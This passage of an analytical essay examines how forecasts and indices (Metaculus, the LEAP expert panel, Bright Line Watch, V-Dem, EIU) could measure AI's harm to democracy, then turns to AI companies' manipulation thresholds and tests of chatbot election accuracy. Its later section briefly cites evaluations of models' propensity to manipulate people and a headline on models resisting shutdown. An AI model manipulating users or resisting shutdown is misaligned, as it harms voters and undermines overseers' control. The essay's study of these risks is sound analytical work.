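A price of 82% is therefore mostly a guess about how one person will read the evidence, and it may not be the traders' best guess. A trader who believes the chance is 90% can pay 82 for a bet that returns 100 if the answer is yes, an expected gain of about 10%. But if the money is stuck until January 2028, that trader may prefer a bet that pays out next month, leaving the price at 82%.

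### Waiting for somebody to say it

Metaculus has tried to avoid this by asking whether a particular person or company would make a particular statement. *Will a politician claim they lost a major election* (2023) asked whether, before 2025, a politician in a G20 country would blame a defeat on a deepfake image, video or audio recording. The final forecast from 187 people was 1%, and Metaculus resolved the question as no.

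The 1% makes the forecasters look better than they were. Metaculus' baseline score is zero for someone who answers 50% throughout and negative for someone who does worse. The crowd scored −51.7 on this question, the same as a constant forecast of about 65% yes. Forecasters probably expected such a claim for much of the nineteen months, then lowered their estimates as the deadline approached.

Their mistake is weak evidence about whether deepfakes affected elections. The answer depended on whether a losing candidate blamed a deepfake, so it could be yes even if the deepfake changed no votes, and no if a deepfake decided an election without the loser knowing it. The two elections people cite most often were in Slovakia and Romania, neither of which is a G20 member country, so a losing candidate who blamed a deepfake there would not have counted.

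In a second question, Metaculus (2023) asked whether Meta, the owner of Facebook, would claim that there had been AI-driven "coordinated inauthentic behavior" to influence the 2024 US presidential election. The quoted phrase is Meta's term for networks of fake accounts that work together to mislead people. Meta was well placed to find such networks, but it also decided how hard to look and what to publish. If it had cut its investigations team, a yes would have been less likely, whatever foreign governments were doing. "AI-driven" also needs a definition, because it could cover anything from human operators using AI to make profile pictures to a network run entirely by AI.

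Metaculus also used the Meta question in a conditional pair, asking forecasters when concern about AI would become mainstream in the United States if Meta made such a claim and if it did not. Conditional forecasts like these look like a way to measure one event's effect on another.

### Democracy after AGI

Other questions concern a much later period. In *Five years after AGI, how much democracy will there be?*, Metaculus user will_aldred (2024) asked forecasters about the world five years after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The 36 forecasters estimated 13%, with a range of roughly 8% to 27%.

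The headline does not specify what the percentage measures. According to the figure Metaculus uses in a related question, about 1.05 billion people lived in liberal democracies in 2023, or 13% of the world's population. If the new question measures the same thing, the forecasters expected almost no change. But someone who compared their forecast with Metaculus' *What fraction of the world's population will live in a democracy* (2021), where the estimate for 2040 is 52.5%, could wrongly conclude that AGI would destroy most of the world's democracies. The 2021 question probably uses a looser definition of democracy, since V-Dem puts the current share at only 26%.

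If V-Dem's categories determine the answer to the AGI question, reclassifying one large country could also change that answer substantially. When V-Dem reclassified the United States as an electoral democracy in March 2026, it removed about 343 million people from the liberal democracy category, a third of its 2023 total.

The question closes on 1 January 2036, so five years can pass after AGI only if it arrives by the start of 2031. People would also have to agree on when it arrived. Because the forecast assumes AGI, estimating what AGI would change also requires a matching forecast for a world without it.

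### The expert panel's question

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly asks for such comparisons through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which has surveyed experts roughly once a month since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the original 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. The panel also included 60 "superforecasters", who had excellent records in earlier forecasting contests, and about 1,400 members of the American public. It has no separate category for people who study democracy.

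In its ninth survey, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how many of the world's ten largest economies the EIU would class as authoritarian in future years. The EIU currently classes two of them, China and Russia, as authoritarian. With no assumption about AI, the median expert and the median superforecaster expected the number to stay about the same through 2040. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert gave a roughly 25% chance of four or more and a 5% chance of five or more.

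One advantage of the question is that anyone can resolve it by counting the labels the EIU publishes, without deciding whether AI caused a particular country's decline. Another is that the count can fall as well as rise.

The 25% forecast is also a strong claim, because at least two of the other eight economies (the United States, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom, India, France, Italy and Canada) would have to become authoritarian. If each had the same independent chance of doing so, that chance would have to be about 12%, and the probability of at least one becoming authoritarian would be about 64%.

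Democracies may instead fail together, for example because leaders copy each other or face the same crisis. The average chance per country could then be lower, but no lower than about 7%, because a 25% chance of losing at least two of the eight and a 5% chance of losing at least three imply at least 0.55 expected losses.

### How far the United States would have to fall

The EIU calls a country authoritarian when it scores 4 or less out of 10. The table shows how far three of the eight democracies were from that threshold in 2025.

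| Country | Score for 2025 | Fall needed | Average yearly fall needed by 2040 | Actual change in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 7.65 | 3.65 | 0.24 | −0.20 |
| India | 6.96 | 2.96 | 0.20 | −0.33 |
| Canada | 9.08 | 5.08 | 0.34 | +0.40 |

For the United States' EIU label to change by 2040, its score would have to fall every year by slightly more than it did in 2025. If the losses were spread evenly over the index's five categories, the total fall would equal about 22 of the 60 answers changing from the best mark to the worst. For the label to change by 2030, the score would have to fall by 0.73 a year.

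Forecasters on Metaculus expect much less. They estimate that the American score will be 7.08 in 2040, with a range of 6.26 to 7.68. Even a score at the bottom of that range would make the country a flawed democracy, two categories above authoritarian. India is closer to the line and would cross it in about nine years at its 2025 pace.

Many serious declines would therefore leave LEAP's count unchanged. If the United States fell to Georgia's score of 4.36, the EIU would class it as a hybrid regime and the count would still be two, even though V-Dem already considers Georgia an autocracy. The V-Dem Institute (2026) identified ten countries that had newly begun to autocratize, including Italy, the United Kingdom and the United States, which are among LEAP's eight democracies. None of those declines came close to changing the count. Under V-Dem's labels, the count would begin at three, because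 V-Dem classes India as an autocracy.

The number could also change without any country becoming more or less democratic. Brazil's economy is about the size of Canada's, and the list of the ten largest will probably change by 2040. If LEAP counts whichever economies are largest then, the number would rise if an authoritarian country replaced a democracy on the list, and fall if a democracy replaced Russia. The institute describes the 25% as the chance that two of today's eight democracies backslide, which is correct only if the list stays the same or its changes cancel out.

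An advantage of a high threshold is that hardly anyone would argue the damage was too small to count if the EIU put the United States at 4. The question is a reasonable test for disaster in the richest democracies, but it would miss most of the backsliding recorded so far.

### A conditional forecast is not a causal effect

The institute writes that its scenarios allow it to "partially identify" the extra risk from rapid AI progress. The identification is only partial because the gap between two conditional forecasts can come from something other than AI.

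Suppose AI has no effect on democracy, and there is a 50% chance that an intense rivalry between the United States and China lasts through the 2030s. The rivalry would make governments spend more on AI, so rapid AI progress has a 40% chance with it and a 10% chance without it. The rivalry would also give leaders an excuse to silence their critics, so the chance of at least four authoritarian economies is 20% with it and 4% without it.

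A forecaster who learns that AI progress was rapid should conclude that there was probably a rivalry. Rapid progress happens with a probability of 0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.10, or 25%, and four-fifths of that comes from worlds with rivalry. The correct conditional forecasts are then:

if progress is rapid: 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 4% = 16.8%

if progress is not rapid: 0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 4% = 10.4%

The forecasts differ by about six points even though speeding up AI would do no damage. A causal effect is the change that would follow if somebody sped up AI and changed nothing else. A conditional forecast also reflects whatever else forecasters can infer about the world from the speed of AI.

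LEAP's experts had causal mechanisms in mind. Those who expected more authoritarian economies wrote that rapid progress strengthens the tools of surveillance, censorship and repression, and widens the range of possible political outcomes. Their explanations are evidence of why they gave their answers, but not of how much of the gap comes from those mechanisms. The institute sometimes writes as if someone could move the world from one scenario to another. On global catastrophes, it says that "moving from the slow world to the rapid world" implies a five-fold increase in risk.

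The comparison for democracy is between rapid progress and no assumption about AI, and the second forecast already includes the possibility of rapid progress. This makes the gap smaller. If p is the chance of rapid progress:

gap to the forecast with no assumption = (1 − p) × gap to a world without rapid progress

With p at 25%, a 20-point difference between rapid and non-rapid worlds would show up as only 15 points.

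Rapid AI progress would change much more than politics. In the next survey, Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expected that under rapid progress, advanced economies would grow by 5% in 2050, more than double the recent rate, and American life expectancy would be 95 in 2100, compared with 85 under slow progress. Faster growth might calm politics, or it might enrich a few owners and leave workers with less power. Any real effect on the count would combine these changes with the effects of surveillance and propaganda, so a small difference could be the result of large harms and large benefits that offset each other.

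### Who decides whether progress was rapid?

The scenarios describe what AI can do but not how people use it. In the text Murphy and colleagues published in 2025, rapid progress means that by the end of 2030 AI can write a prize-winning novel, run a company as well as a highly competent chief executive, and outperform every freelance software engineer. Robots can fix the plumbing in any home. The text does not mention censorship or government surveillance. A government could have all of these capabilities and never use them against its citizens, or have much weaker AI that its police use constantly.

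The institute plans to ask its panel, or a similar one, in December 2030 whether the slow, moderate or rapid scenario fits best. The panel could choose the rapid scenario even if part of it, such as robots that can fix plumbing, hasn't happened, provided that the other two fit worse.

titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, pointed out that a forecast of this vote is different from a forecast of progress. The first survey asked what percentage of panellists would choose each scenario, but the institute reported the average answer for rapid progress, 23%, as the chance that it would happen. The institute corrected the wording after the criticism. It defended asking about a vote because a vote gives it something to score, while people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true.

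In an example from titotal, a forecaster thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. They expect the panel to recognise it 90% of the time if it happens, and to wrongly announce it 20% of the time if it doesn't. The chance of a rapid verdict is then 0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20, or 36%, which is 13 percentage points higher than the chance of rapid progress.

The same doubt would affect the democracy forecast if the panel decides whether its condition holds. With those figures, progress would be rapid in only 57% of the cases where the panel said it was. Suppose the forecaster puts the chance of four or more authoritarian economies at 25% if progress is rapid and 5% otherwise. If the panel says progress was rapid, the right forecast would be about 16%. Two experts with the same beliefs about AI and democracy could give different answers because one trusted the panel more.

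### Only one scenario will happen

Once the panel votes, the institute can score only the forecasts for the chosen scenario and the unconditional forecasts. If progress is rapid, nobody will see how many of the large economies would have been authoritarian in 2040 after ten years of slow progress, which is the figure needed to measure the effect of rapid progress.

Even the forecasts that can be scored will be tested against only one result. Suppose one expert gave a 25% chance of four or more and another gave 10%. If the count reaches four, the result favours the first expert by 2.5 to 1. If it does not, the result favours the second by only 1.2 to 1, so the most likely outcome would barely distinguish them. Scoring would also have to wait until the EIU publishes its 2040 scores, assuming it is still producing its index. Polity's makers seem to have stopped producing theirs.

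The institute could reduce the influence of politics by choosing a condition that changes the speed of AI for reasons unrelated to politics. For example, it could ask forecasters to suppose that researchers find that current training methods stop working past a certain point. This would imitate the study of Chinese facial recognition, which used the weather to separate the effect of cameras from the reasons for buying them. The answers would still be experts' beliefs about an effect, since the discovery would either happen or not, and only one of those outcomes could be observed.

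### When the question names AI as the cause

In the same survey, the institute asked for the probability that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050, a question that requires a causal judgement.

| | Median expert | Median superforecaster | General public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of such an event by the end of 2050 | 62% | 70% | 35% |

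Experts and superforecasters who assumed such an event would occur gave it a 25% chance by 2031. For the experts, this implies a probability of roughly 16% (0.62 × 0.25). The most common expectations were AI-introduced errors in critical infrastructure and cyberattacks, followed by military systems.

Investigators can often trace events like these. After a power grid fails, engineers can examine the logs, find the command that shut it down and identify the software that issued it. They may still disagree about a case in which an operator ignored a warning and the AI made things worse. But the event has a time and place, and any deaths are easier to count than weakened norms.

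In its question about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics, the institute explains how to judge AI's contribution to an outcome with a clearer product. A solution that people reached with "substantial" help from AI can count, but a majority of five specialists must agree that the AI's part is original and important, and "likely could not have been produced without the AI". The Clay Mathematics Institute, which set the problems, must also report that a solution exists. In 2025, the median expert gave a 60% chance of this by 2040.

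A panel could vote on whether a country's courts would have been weakened without AI, and a forecasting question based on that vote would resolve on time, but the result would depend heavily on who sat on the panel. Five specialists judging a proof can read it, ask how its author worked and compare it with decades of failed attempts, whereas the panel would have no equivalent document to read.

Some surveys use a single threshold for harm to democracy and physical harm. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026), the 272 experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. They gave 18 of 24 risks a more than 10% chance of causing one, but because deaths or financial losses alone would qualify, a high estimate need not reflect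 any worry about democracy.

LEAP's harm question counts political damage only if it also kills people or costs a great deal of money. If Ines had taken the invented republic's case to the institute, it would not have counted under either question. The forged recordings killed nobody, and a court-ordered rerun and a licensing rule in a country of ten million people would cost far less than $100 billion. The republic is also not among the ten largest economies, so its decline could not change how many of them are authoritarian.

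## Does a list of specific events settle more cleanly than an index?

The count of authoritarian economies would miss nearly every decline short of a disaster, and V-Dem's scores are published late and change with each release. Another approach is to list in advance the events that would damage democracy, then check which ones happen. Metaculus has done this for the United States with Bright Line Watch, which surveys American political scientists.

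The US Democracy Threat Index has 39 questions, each about an observable event in a two-year period. According to Metaculus (2025), the current periods are 2025–2026 and 2027–2028, and forecasters compete for $10,000 in prizes. Bright Line Watch started from democratic principles in six areas and attached events to them. One principle is that politicians who lose elections concede, and a matching question is whether two or more major-party candidates for governor or senator will refuse to do so after competitive races. Another is whether the authorities will "transfer any current or former U.S. citizen to a prison abroad". A third, Metaculus' *Will the habeas corpus be suspended for any group of people* (2025), concerns the right to have a court review one's detention.

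About thirty of the questions appear in Bright Line Watch's lists and reports, and none of them mentions AI. In the "Information integrity & influence" area, where deepfakes might seem to belong, two of the questions are about payments to groups linked to the president. A deepfake or surveillance system could affect the index only by contributing to a listed event, such as a candidate's refusal to concede.

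The index is the average of the probabilities:

index = sum of the 39 probabilities ÷ 39

An event that has already happened counts as 100%, so the index is also the share of the events that forecasters expect to happen. An index of 39% means they expect about 15 of the 39 events. Every question has the same weight. Forecasters gave a 3% chance that any state would lose its law against lawsuits meant to silence critics. If that happened, the index would rise by about 2.5 points, roughly as much as if a president suspended habeas corpus.

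### Eleven events so far

Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) reports that 11 of the 37 events it was still tracking for 2025–2026 had happened by August 2026. They include pardons for at least ten of the president's associates, White House orders to target prominent critics, federal investigations of at least five leading universities, and a court finding that part of the executive branch was in contempt. Four of the 11 had happened before the formal launch in December 2025. Of the seven that happened later, five were the ones that forecasters had considered most likely.

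The other 26 questions can settle as yes on any day, but as no only after 31 December 2026, unless the event becomes impossible. Their probabilities therefore tend to fall as the deadline approaches, even if the danger stays the same. Bright Line Watch corrects for this by assuming that the risk per day is constant and converting each forecast to a 100-day period:

100-day risk = 1 − (1 − probability)^(100 ÷ days left)

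In August, with 142 days left, forecasters gave a 45% chance that the Justice Department would announce an investigation or prosecution of a leading opposition figure, equivalent to a risk of about 34% over 100 days. If the forecast on 1 January had been 60%, the 100-day risk then would have been only 22%. The published probability would have fallen by 15 points while the 100-day risk grew by half. Adjusted for the time remaining, the risk on this question did rise, while the risk on most of the others stayed fairly stable.

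### Four questions that went wrong

The Metaculus question *Will DOJ or FTC approve a $5bn merger or acquisition* asked about an approval by the Department of Justice or the Federal Trade Commission "after a related $1m expenditure to a group or cryptocurrency linked to the president". It attracted 102 forecasters. Two AI forecasting systems, Preseen and FutureSearch, then cited earlier deals that might already count, including Capital One's purchase of the credit card company Discover. Metaculus looked into these deals and annulled the question. It decided that the criteria misstated the agencies' role, because the agencies review mergers and can sue to stop them but do not normally approve them. The criteria also required information about when the agencies became involved, which is not public.

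Metaculus' *Will U.S. federal military forces be deployed for non-routine domestic missions* (2025) required deployments in at least three large metropolitan areas. Metaculus settled it as yes for 2025–2026 within weeks of opening it, later annulled that result as a mistake, and relaunched the question in July 2026. Bright Line Watch does not explain the mistake, but the wording is ambiguous. National Guard troops can serve under a state governor or the president, and "federal military forces" may cover only the second group. Metaculus' *How many U.S. metro areas with more than 500k people* names the "federalized National Guard", and its 133 forecasters expected five areas to qualify before the midterm elections.

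In the other two cases, forecasters missed an event that had already happened. One question asked whether a senior military leader on active duty would join an election campaign or accept a civilian executive position. On 20 January 2026, Nancy Lacore, a former vice admiral and Chief of Navy Reserve, filed to run for the House of Representatives. She had left active duty less than six months earlier, which was recent enough to count under the question's criteria. When Metaculus settled the question as yes, months after the filing, forecasters still gave the event a 7% chance. Anyone who read only the headline could reasonably have thought that Lacore did not count.

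The other missed event was a contract worth over $100 million that the Department of Homeland Security awarded without competition to GEO Group. The company had given $1 million to MAGA Inc., a political committee linked to President Trump. Forecasters had put the chance of such an event at 13%. The question required only that the benefit follow a related payment, so nobody had to prove that the money bought the contract.

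Thirteen questions for 2025–2026 had either settled as yes or been through an annulment, and four of them had gone wrong. That is a poor record for events chosen because people could observe them. Settling any of the 26 open questions as no in January will also be difficult, because it means establishing that nothing in two years of American politics met the question's criteria. The Lacore and GEO Group cases show how easily people miss such events.

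### Human and AI forecasters as a test of clarity

Bright Line Watch compared the Metaculus forecasts with those of three AI systems: Preseen, FutureSearch and Mantic. All three have done well in Metaculus tournaments against hundreds of human and AI entrants. The correlation between the Metaculus forecast and the median AI forecast was 0.88 for 2027–2028 but only 0.30 for the unsettled questions of 2025–2026.

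Forecasters disagreed more about 2025–2026 than about 2027–2028, even though the near future should be easier to agree on. For the earlier period, they also had to decide whether something that had already happened met the criteria. The table shows the six questions where this caused the largest disagreements.

| Event in 2025–2026 | Metaculus | Mantic | Preseen | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
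| Military leader joins a campaign | 7% | 24% | 100% | 99% |
| Large contract after a payment | 13% | 31% | 97% | 92% |
| A state loses its law against silencing lawsuits | 3% | 5% | 98% | 61% |
| Investigation or prosecution of a leading opponent | 45% | 41% | 84% | 89% |
| Government alters or delays a major economic indicator | 25% | 14% | 38% | 85% |
| Officials order police not to enforce a court order | 19% | 8% | 67% | 14% |

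The first two rows are the missed events. Preseen and FutureSearch rated both as near-certain, but Mantic rated both as unlikely. Bright Line Watch judged the evidence in the other four too weak to recommend settling them as yes. The AI systems also disagreed on the last question, at 67% and 14%. One dispute is whether a delay to economic data counts if a government shutdown caused it.

The gap between 0.30 and 0.88 exaggerates the effect of unclear wording. Many of the 2027–2028 questions concern events that have just happened and that everybody expects to happen again, which raises the correlation. Without those questions it is 0.65, still about twice the figure for 2025–2026, so a good part of the disagreement probably comes from differences in how people and machines read the criteria.

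### Adjusting for pessimistic experts

Political scientists have also forecast many of these events, but their record on earlier ones is poor. Bright Line Watch's *The Accuracy of Expert Forecasts of Negative Democratic Events* found that they overestimated the probability of bad events. The quarter who rated US democracy lowest overestimated it most, and their forecasts were only slightly better than chance.

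Bright Line Watch now publishes an adjusted forecast beside the raw one. It developed the method with Andrew Little, who also co-wrote the paper questioning whether backsliding is real. The method compares experts' past forecasts with how often the events happened, then fits a curve that converts one into the other. If events that experts had put at 50% happened about one time in seven, a new forecast of 50% becomes 14%. Bright Line Watch's *Violence, redistricting, and democratic norms in Trump’s America* (2025) gives these examples for 2025–2026:

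| Event | Raw expert forecast | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| President suspends habeas corpus | 50% | 14% |
| President invokes the Insurrection Act, which allows the use of troops at home | 65% | 30% |
| US citizen sent to a prison abroad | 70% | 41% |
| Government alters or delays economic data | 80% | 65% |

After the adjustment, the experts' forecasts for ten events differed from those on Metaculus by a median of nine points and were lower for six of the ten.

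The September 2025 curve is weak because it came from the first Trump term, and the second has been different. The adjusted expert forecast gave a 41% chance that senior Justice Department officials would override normal procedures in a case against a critic of the president. Metaculus forecasters gave 67%, and the event happened. But it is too early to conclude that the adjustment is wrong, because most questions can settle early only as yes, which will make pessimists look more accurate than they are until the period ends.

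### Events accumulate while the rating rises

Bright Line Watch's experts rated US democracy at 67 out of 100 in November 2024 and at 53 in April 2025, the lowest rating since the surveys began in 2017. By July 2026 the rating had risen to 60, while the number of listed events kept growing. Both can happen at once because the list counts everything since January 2025, while the experts rate the current state of the country. For example, if a president issued pardons in 2025 and then lost several court cases, the pardons would stay on the list even though the losses could raise the rating.

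The rating can also show changes within a year, which V-Dem's yearly score cannot. Both fell steeply in 2025, but Bright Line Watch's *The Persistence of Diminished Democracy in a Second Trump Presidency* (2026) found that the rating fell in the first few months of the year and then stopped falling.

A forecast of the Bright Line Watch rating can be hard to settle because there may be more than one figure to settle it against. Metaculus' *How will Bright Line Watch experts rate US democracy* (2025) asks for the rating at the end of each year. For 2025, Metaculus forecasters expected 50 and Mantic expected 52. The survey ran from 22 December 2025 to 7 January 2026, and on 3 January American forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Experts who answered before the raid gave an average of 60, and those who answered after it gave 56. Bright Line Watch's later report gives 58 for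 the whole survey. Both forecasts were too low on all three figures, but a forecast of 59 would have been one point too low against the 60 and three points too high against the 56.

Metaculus forecasters expect a rating of 51 at the end of 2026, which would be a record low, while Mantic and FutureSearch both expect 56. A fall from 60 to 51 in about five months would be steep, though the rating fell by more between November 2024 and February 2025.

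### Who chooses the events?

In *The Metaculus Democracy Threat Index*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander praises the index because anyone can read its questions and see how they combine, and because it leaves little room for biased experts. He particularly likes its use of probabilities. Governments almost never cancel elections, so a yes-or-no record of cancellations would rarely change, but a rise in the forecast from 10% to 50% would be a warning long before anything happened.

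His main objection is that somebody still has to choose the questions. Bright Line Watch mentions cryptocurrency among the ways of paying a president, and so far only Republicans have enriched themselves through such tokens. Leaving it out would have hidden a real form of corruption, but including it raises the question of whether the selectors searched as hard for forms that Democrats use, which nobody outside the group can check.

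The choice of questions matters most when the list is applied to past years. Bright Line Watch wrote the list in 2025, so it reflects what worried people that year, and Metaculus then filled in results for 2021–2024. Fewer of the events happened under President Biden, but a list written in 2022 might have shown the opposite. Some of the events did happen in Biden's years, such as the indictment of a leading opponent in 2023–2024. Metaculus recorded no case of Justice Department leaders protecting the president's family in those years, but a reader of its announcement thought the plea deal offered to Biden's son should have counted.

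The GEO Group case gives another reason to doubt the earlier results. Metaculus' *Will a U.S. cabinet agency award a $100m firm benefit* (2025) records "No" for both 2021–2022 and 2023–2024. Forecasters competing for prizes missed a qualifying contract in the current period until FutureSearch pointed it out, so whoever checked the earlier years could have missed one too.

Alexander expects the index to become more useful with age, because questions based on the worries of 2025 will be a less partisan way to judge events in 2035. He also asks for a policy on adding new questions, but each new question reflects the worries of the year it was written, which would weaken this advantage.

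He also worries that a crowd could manipulate the index by joining Metaculus and giving extreme answers. Metaculus told him that its use of medians makes this harder, which is true as long as the attackers are a minority. In his article's example, 86 forecasters put the chance that a party would keep an opponent off a state ballot at 3.5%. A hundred more people all answering 99% would move the median to 99%. A market with real money would resist this better, because other traders could profit by betting against the attackers.

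### What a list misses

An event list is most useful when a harm has a date and leaves a public record. Nobody has to wait until March for the result, and V-Dem can't change it by recalculating its model. But a list misses any harm that nobody thought to include. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten gives an example from Turkey, where a university cancelled the diploma of Ekrem İmamoğlu, President Erdoğan's main rival. This made him ineligible, because the constitution requires presidents to have a degree. A question about whether the government would remove a candidate from the ballot might settle as no. V-Dem's experts can lower their ratings whatever method a government uses, though this also lets their own mood affect the score more.

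A list also tends to count attempts however they end. Bright Line Watch asked experts to assume that the Justice Department announces a case against a leading opponent in 2027–2028. The experts gave a 79% chance that prosecutors would file charges and a 7% chance of a conviction by the end of 2030. A prosecution that fails in court still frightens people, but it also shows a court doing its job. Tomas would make the same point about the republic, where the judges caught the fraud.

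Finally, lists take a lot of work to extend to other countries. The American questions refer to the Justice Department, governors and naturalised citizens, so they would need rewriting. Asking 39 questions about each of the 179 countries that V-Dem scores would take almost 7,000 questions for every period, and someone would have to follow the news in every country to settle them. Settling the questions is already difficult in the United States, which gets a lot of news coverage, so the errors elsewhere would probably be worse.

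### Could a list cover AI?

Metaculus already uses the same format for AI. Its AI Diffusion Index has 21 questions on how quickly society adopts the technology, and a smaller index covers whether the world is ready for AGI. Someone could write a similar list of political harms involving AI. The three events below are invented examples.

| Possible event | Record that would settle it | What a yes would leave open |
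|---|---|---|
| A national court cancels an election and gives AI-made material as a reason | The published ruling | Whether the material changed any votes |
| A government confirms using AI to choose people to arrest for protesting | Official statements or court testimony | Whether police would have found them anyway |
| A losing candidate refuses to concede and blames AI-made recordings | The candidate's own words | Whether the recordings existed |

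The second event has the same flaw as the merger question, because governments rarely publish how they choose whom to arrest. The list would record AI repression mainly in countries where courts or journalists can expose it, so an open country could look worse than a closed one.

The first would also need careful wording, because readers could disagree about whether the few mentions of AI in the Romanian ruling make AI a "reason".

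A list would give better evidence about cause if it paired each AI event with the same kind of event without AI. Suppose courts worldwide cancelled four elections over forged or illegal campaign material in 2025–2026, one of them because of AI, and another four in 2029–2030, three of them because of AI. That would suggest AI had replaced older methods of cheating. If the total had instead risen to eight, five of them because of AI, it would seem more likely that AI had added to the harm. Differences between numbers this small could easily be due to chance, and courts might also have become quicker to act, but the comparison would at least distinguish a change in how people cheat from an increase in harm.

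Ines and Tomas could have used such a list in 2026, with one question on whether a court would cancel an election because of AI-made recordings and another on whether a government would make news sites apply for licences. Both would have settled as yes when the ruling and the decree appeared, without waiting for an index. If they had copied the GEO Group wording and asked about licences introduced *after* such a ruling, Ines would have won outright. Tomas would still have said that the president had tried to license the press twice before, but under that wording his objection would not have changed the result.

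## Can tests of AI models or scores of national vulnerability serve as early evidence?

A court ruling or decree can settle a question on the day it appears, but by then the harm has happened. Democracy indices are even slower, and the scores Nord and colleagues published in March 2026 stop at the end of 2025. Some damage may be hard to undo, because a government that controls the courts and the press can obstruct the people trying to restore their independence.

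Forecasters therefore have a reason to look for signals that come before the harm. A model evaluation tests what an AI system can do or tends to do, and a vulnerability index scores how exposed a country is. Results from either might have changed the odds Ines and Tomas accepted in 2026, though they can't settle the bet.

### Thresholds for manipulation

Large AI companies publish safety frameworks that describe which model abilities would call for extra precautions. Google DeepMind calls these thresholds critical capability levels. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside summary, describes them as levels at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company adds safeguards.

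Google DeepMind (2025) introduced such a level for "harmful manipulation" that September. According to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), the level covers models that people could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour "systematically and substantially" in identified high-stakes contexts. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from April 2026, still includes harmful manipulation among its misuse risks. An election is an obvious high-stakes context, but somebody has to identify it as one and decide how large a change counts as substantial. A model can also reach the level before anyone has used it to influence voters.

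Google DeepMind (2026) describes how it tests AI models for manipulation. Researchers record people's opinions on a subject, then randomly assign them to one of three groups. One group gets no AI. The other two interact with a model that tries to steer them, but the model is explicitly instructed to do so in only one of those groups. The researchers then measure opinions again and check whether people act on them. They assess efficacy, which is how much the model changes people's opinions and behavior, and propensity, which is how often it uses manipulation. A model with high efficacy and low propensity might be safe in ordinary use but dangerous when used by a campaign that knows how to instruct it. The company calls its threshold exploratory.

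OpenAI used to have a threshold for persuasion too. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the definition of its "critical" level as a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest. The chatbots in the British persuasion experiments fell far short of that, moving people by about nine points out of 100, but a shift of one point can decide a close race. OpenAI rated GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, as "medium" for persuasion, the second of four levels.

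Two months later the company dropped the category. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three other areas of ability and leaves out persuasion, because OpenAI decided that it did not meet the framework's definition of severe harm. That definition requires thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, so a cancelled election in a country of ten million people would not qualify. Fortune (2025) quotes Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, who thought OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a matter for society and regulators. thezvi agrees that society needs to respond to persuasion, but argues that this does not excuse the company from testing for it.

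The removal matters because a tracked category can produce a public warning quickly. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company could not rule out critical hacking abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. The company had reached that conclusion the night before. The 2025 framework has no equivalent trigger for persuasion.

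OpenAI has since returned to manipulation in another document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which has risk tiers for harmful manipulation, cyber offence, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with EU law, covers the same four risks. Its description of manipulation includes the undermining of democratic processes. Anthropic acknowledged the risk from highly persuasive models in the 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy but set no threshold, on the grounds that nobody yet understood the ability well enough.

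A company's silence about manipulation is weak evidence that its models can't manipulate people. Companies also apply their thresholds only to their own products, so they would miss a freely available model that somebody else had retrained to persuade.

### What chatbots told voters

AI can also harm an election without persuading anybody. A chatbot that gives the wrong registration deadline can keep someone from voting, and anyone can check its answer against the law.

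*New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports the largest such test of the 2026 US midterms. Gardner founded Innovating for the Public Good, the non-profit that commissioned the work. Researchers put common search queries to seven AI products and collected 151,872 answers about 63 close races. In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers on voting logistics were outdated or wrong on a stated fact, and 5.9% could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step.

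Error rates depended more on the product than on the question. About a third of Claude's answers on voting were wrong or out of date, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. If each product supplied the same number of answers, the other four products averaged about 7%. Anthropic, which makes Claude, replied that some of its safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The non-profit said it got comparable results on the web interface. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers.

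Anthropic's objection also applies to other tests. De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026), in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, queried five of six models through developer interfaces, which they warn may lack the election safeguards of the consumer products. They asked each question once, in June, and chose ten states partly because those states' rules had recently changed or were in dispute. The results therefore reflect difficult conditions at one point in time. GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers 89% of the time in English, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 64% of the time. Meta's Muse Spark twice gave the wrong date for election day.

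Published error rates differ mostly because researchers count different things as errors.

| Test in 2026 | What counted as a failure | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gardner, seven products, October | Voting answer outdated or wrong on a stated fact | 13.9% |
| de la Fuente and colleagues, six models, June | Voting answer outdated or wrong | 12% |
| de la Fuente and colleagues, same answers | The same, or missing something a voter needs | 29% |
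| Forum AI, four chatbots, May | Election answer with at least one factual error | Nearly 36% |

The last row comes from Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), whose questions covered election news in general. The first two rows agree closely, even though the researchers used different questions, products and months. About one voting answer in eight was wrong or out of date.

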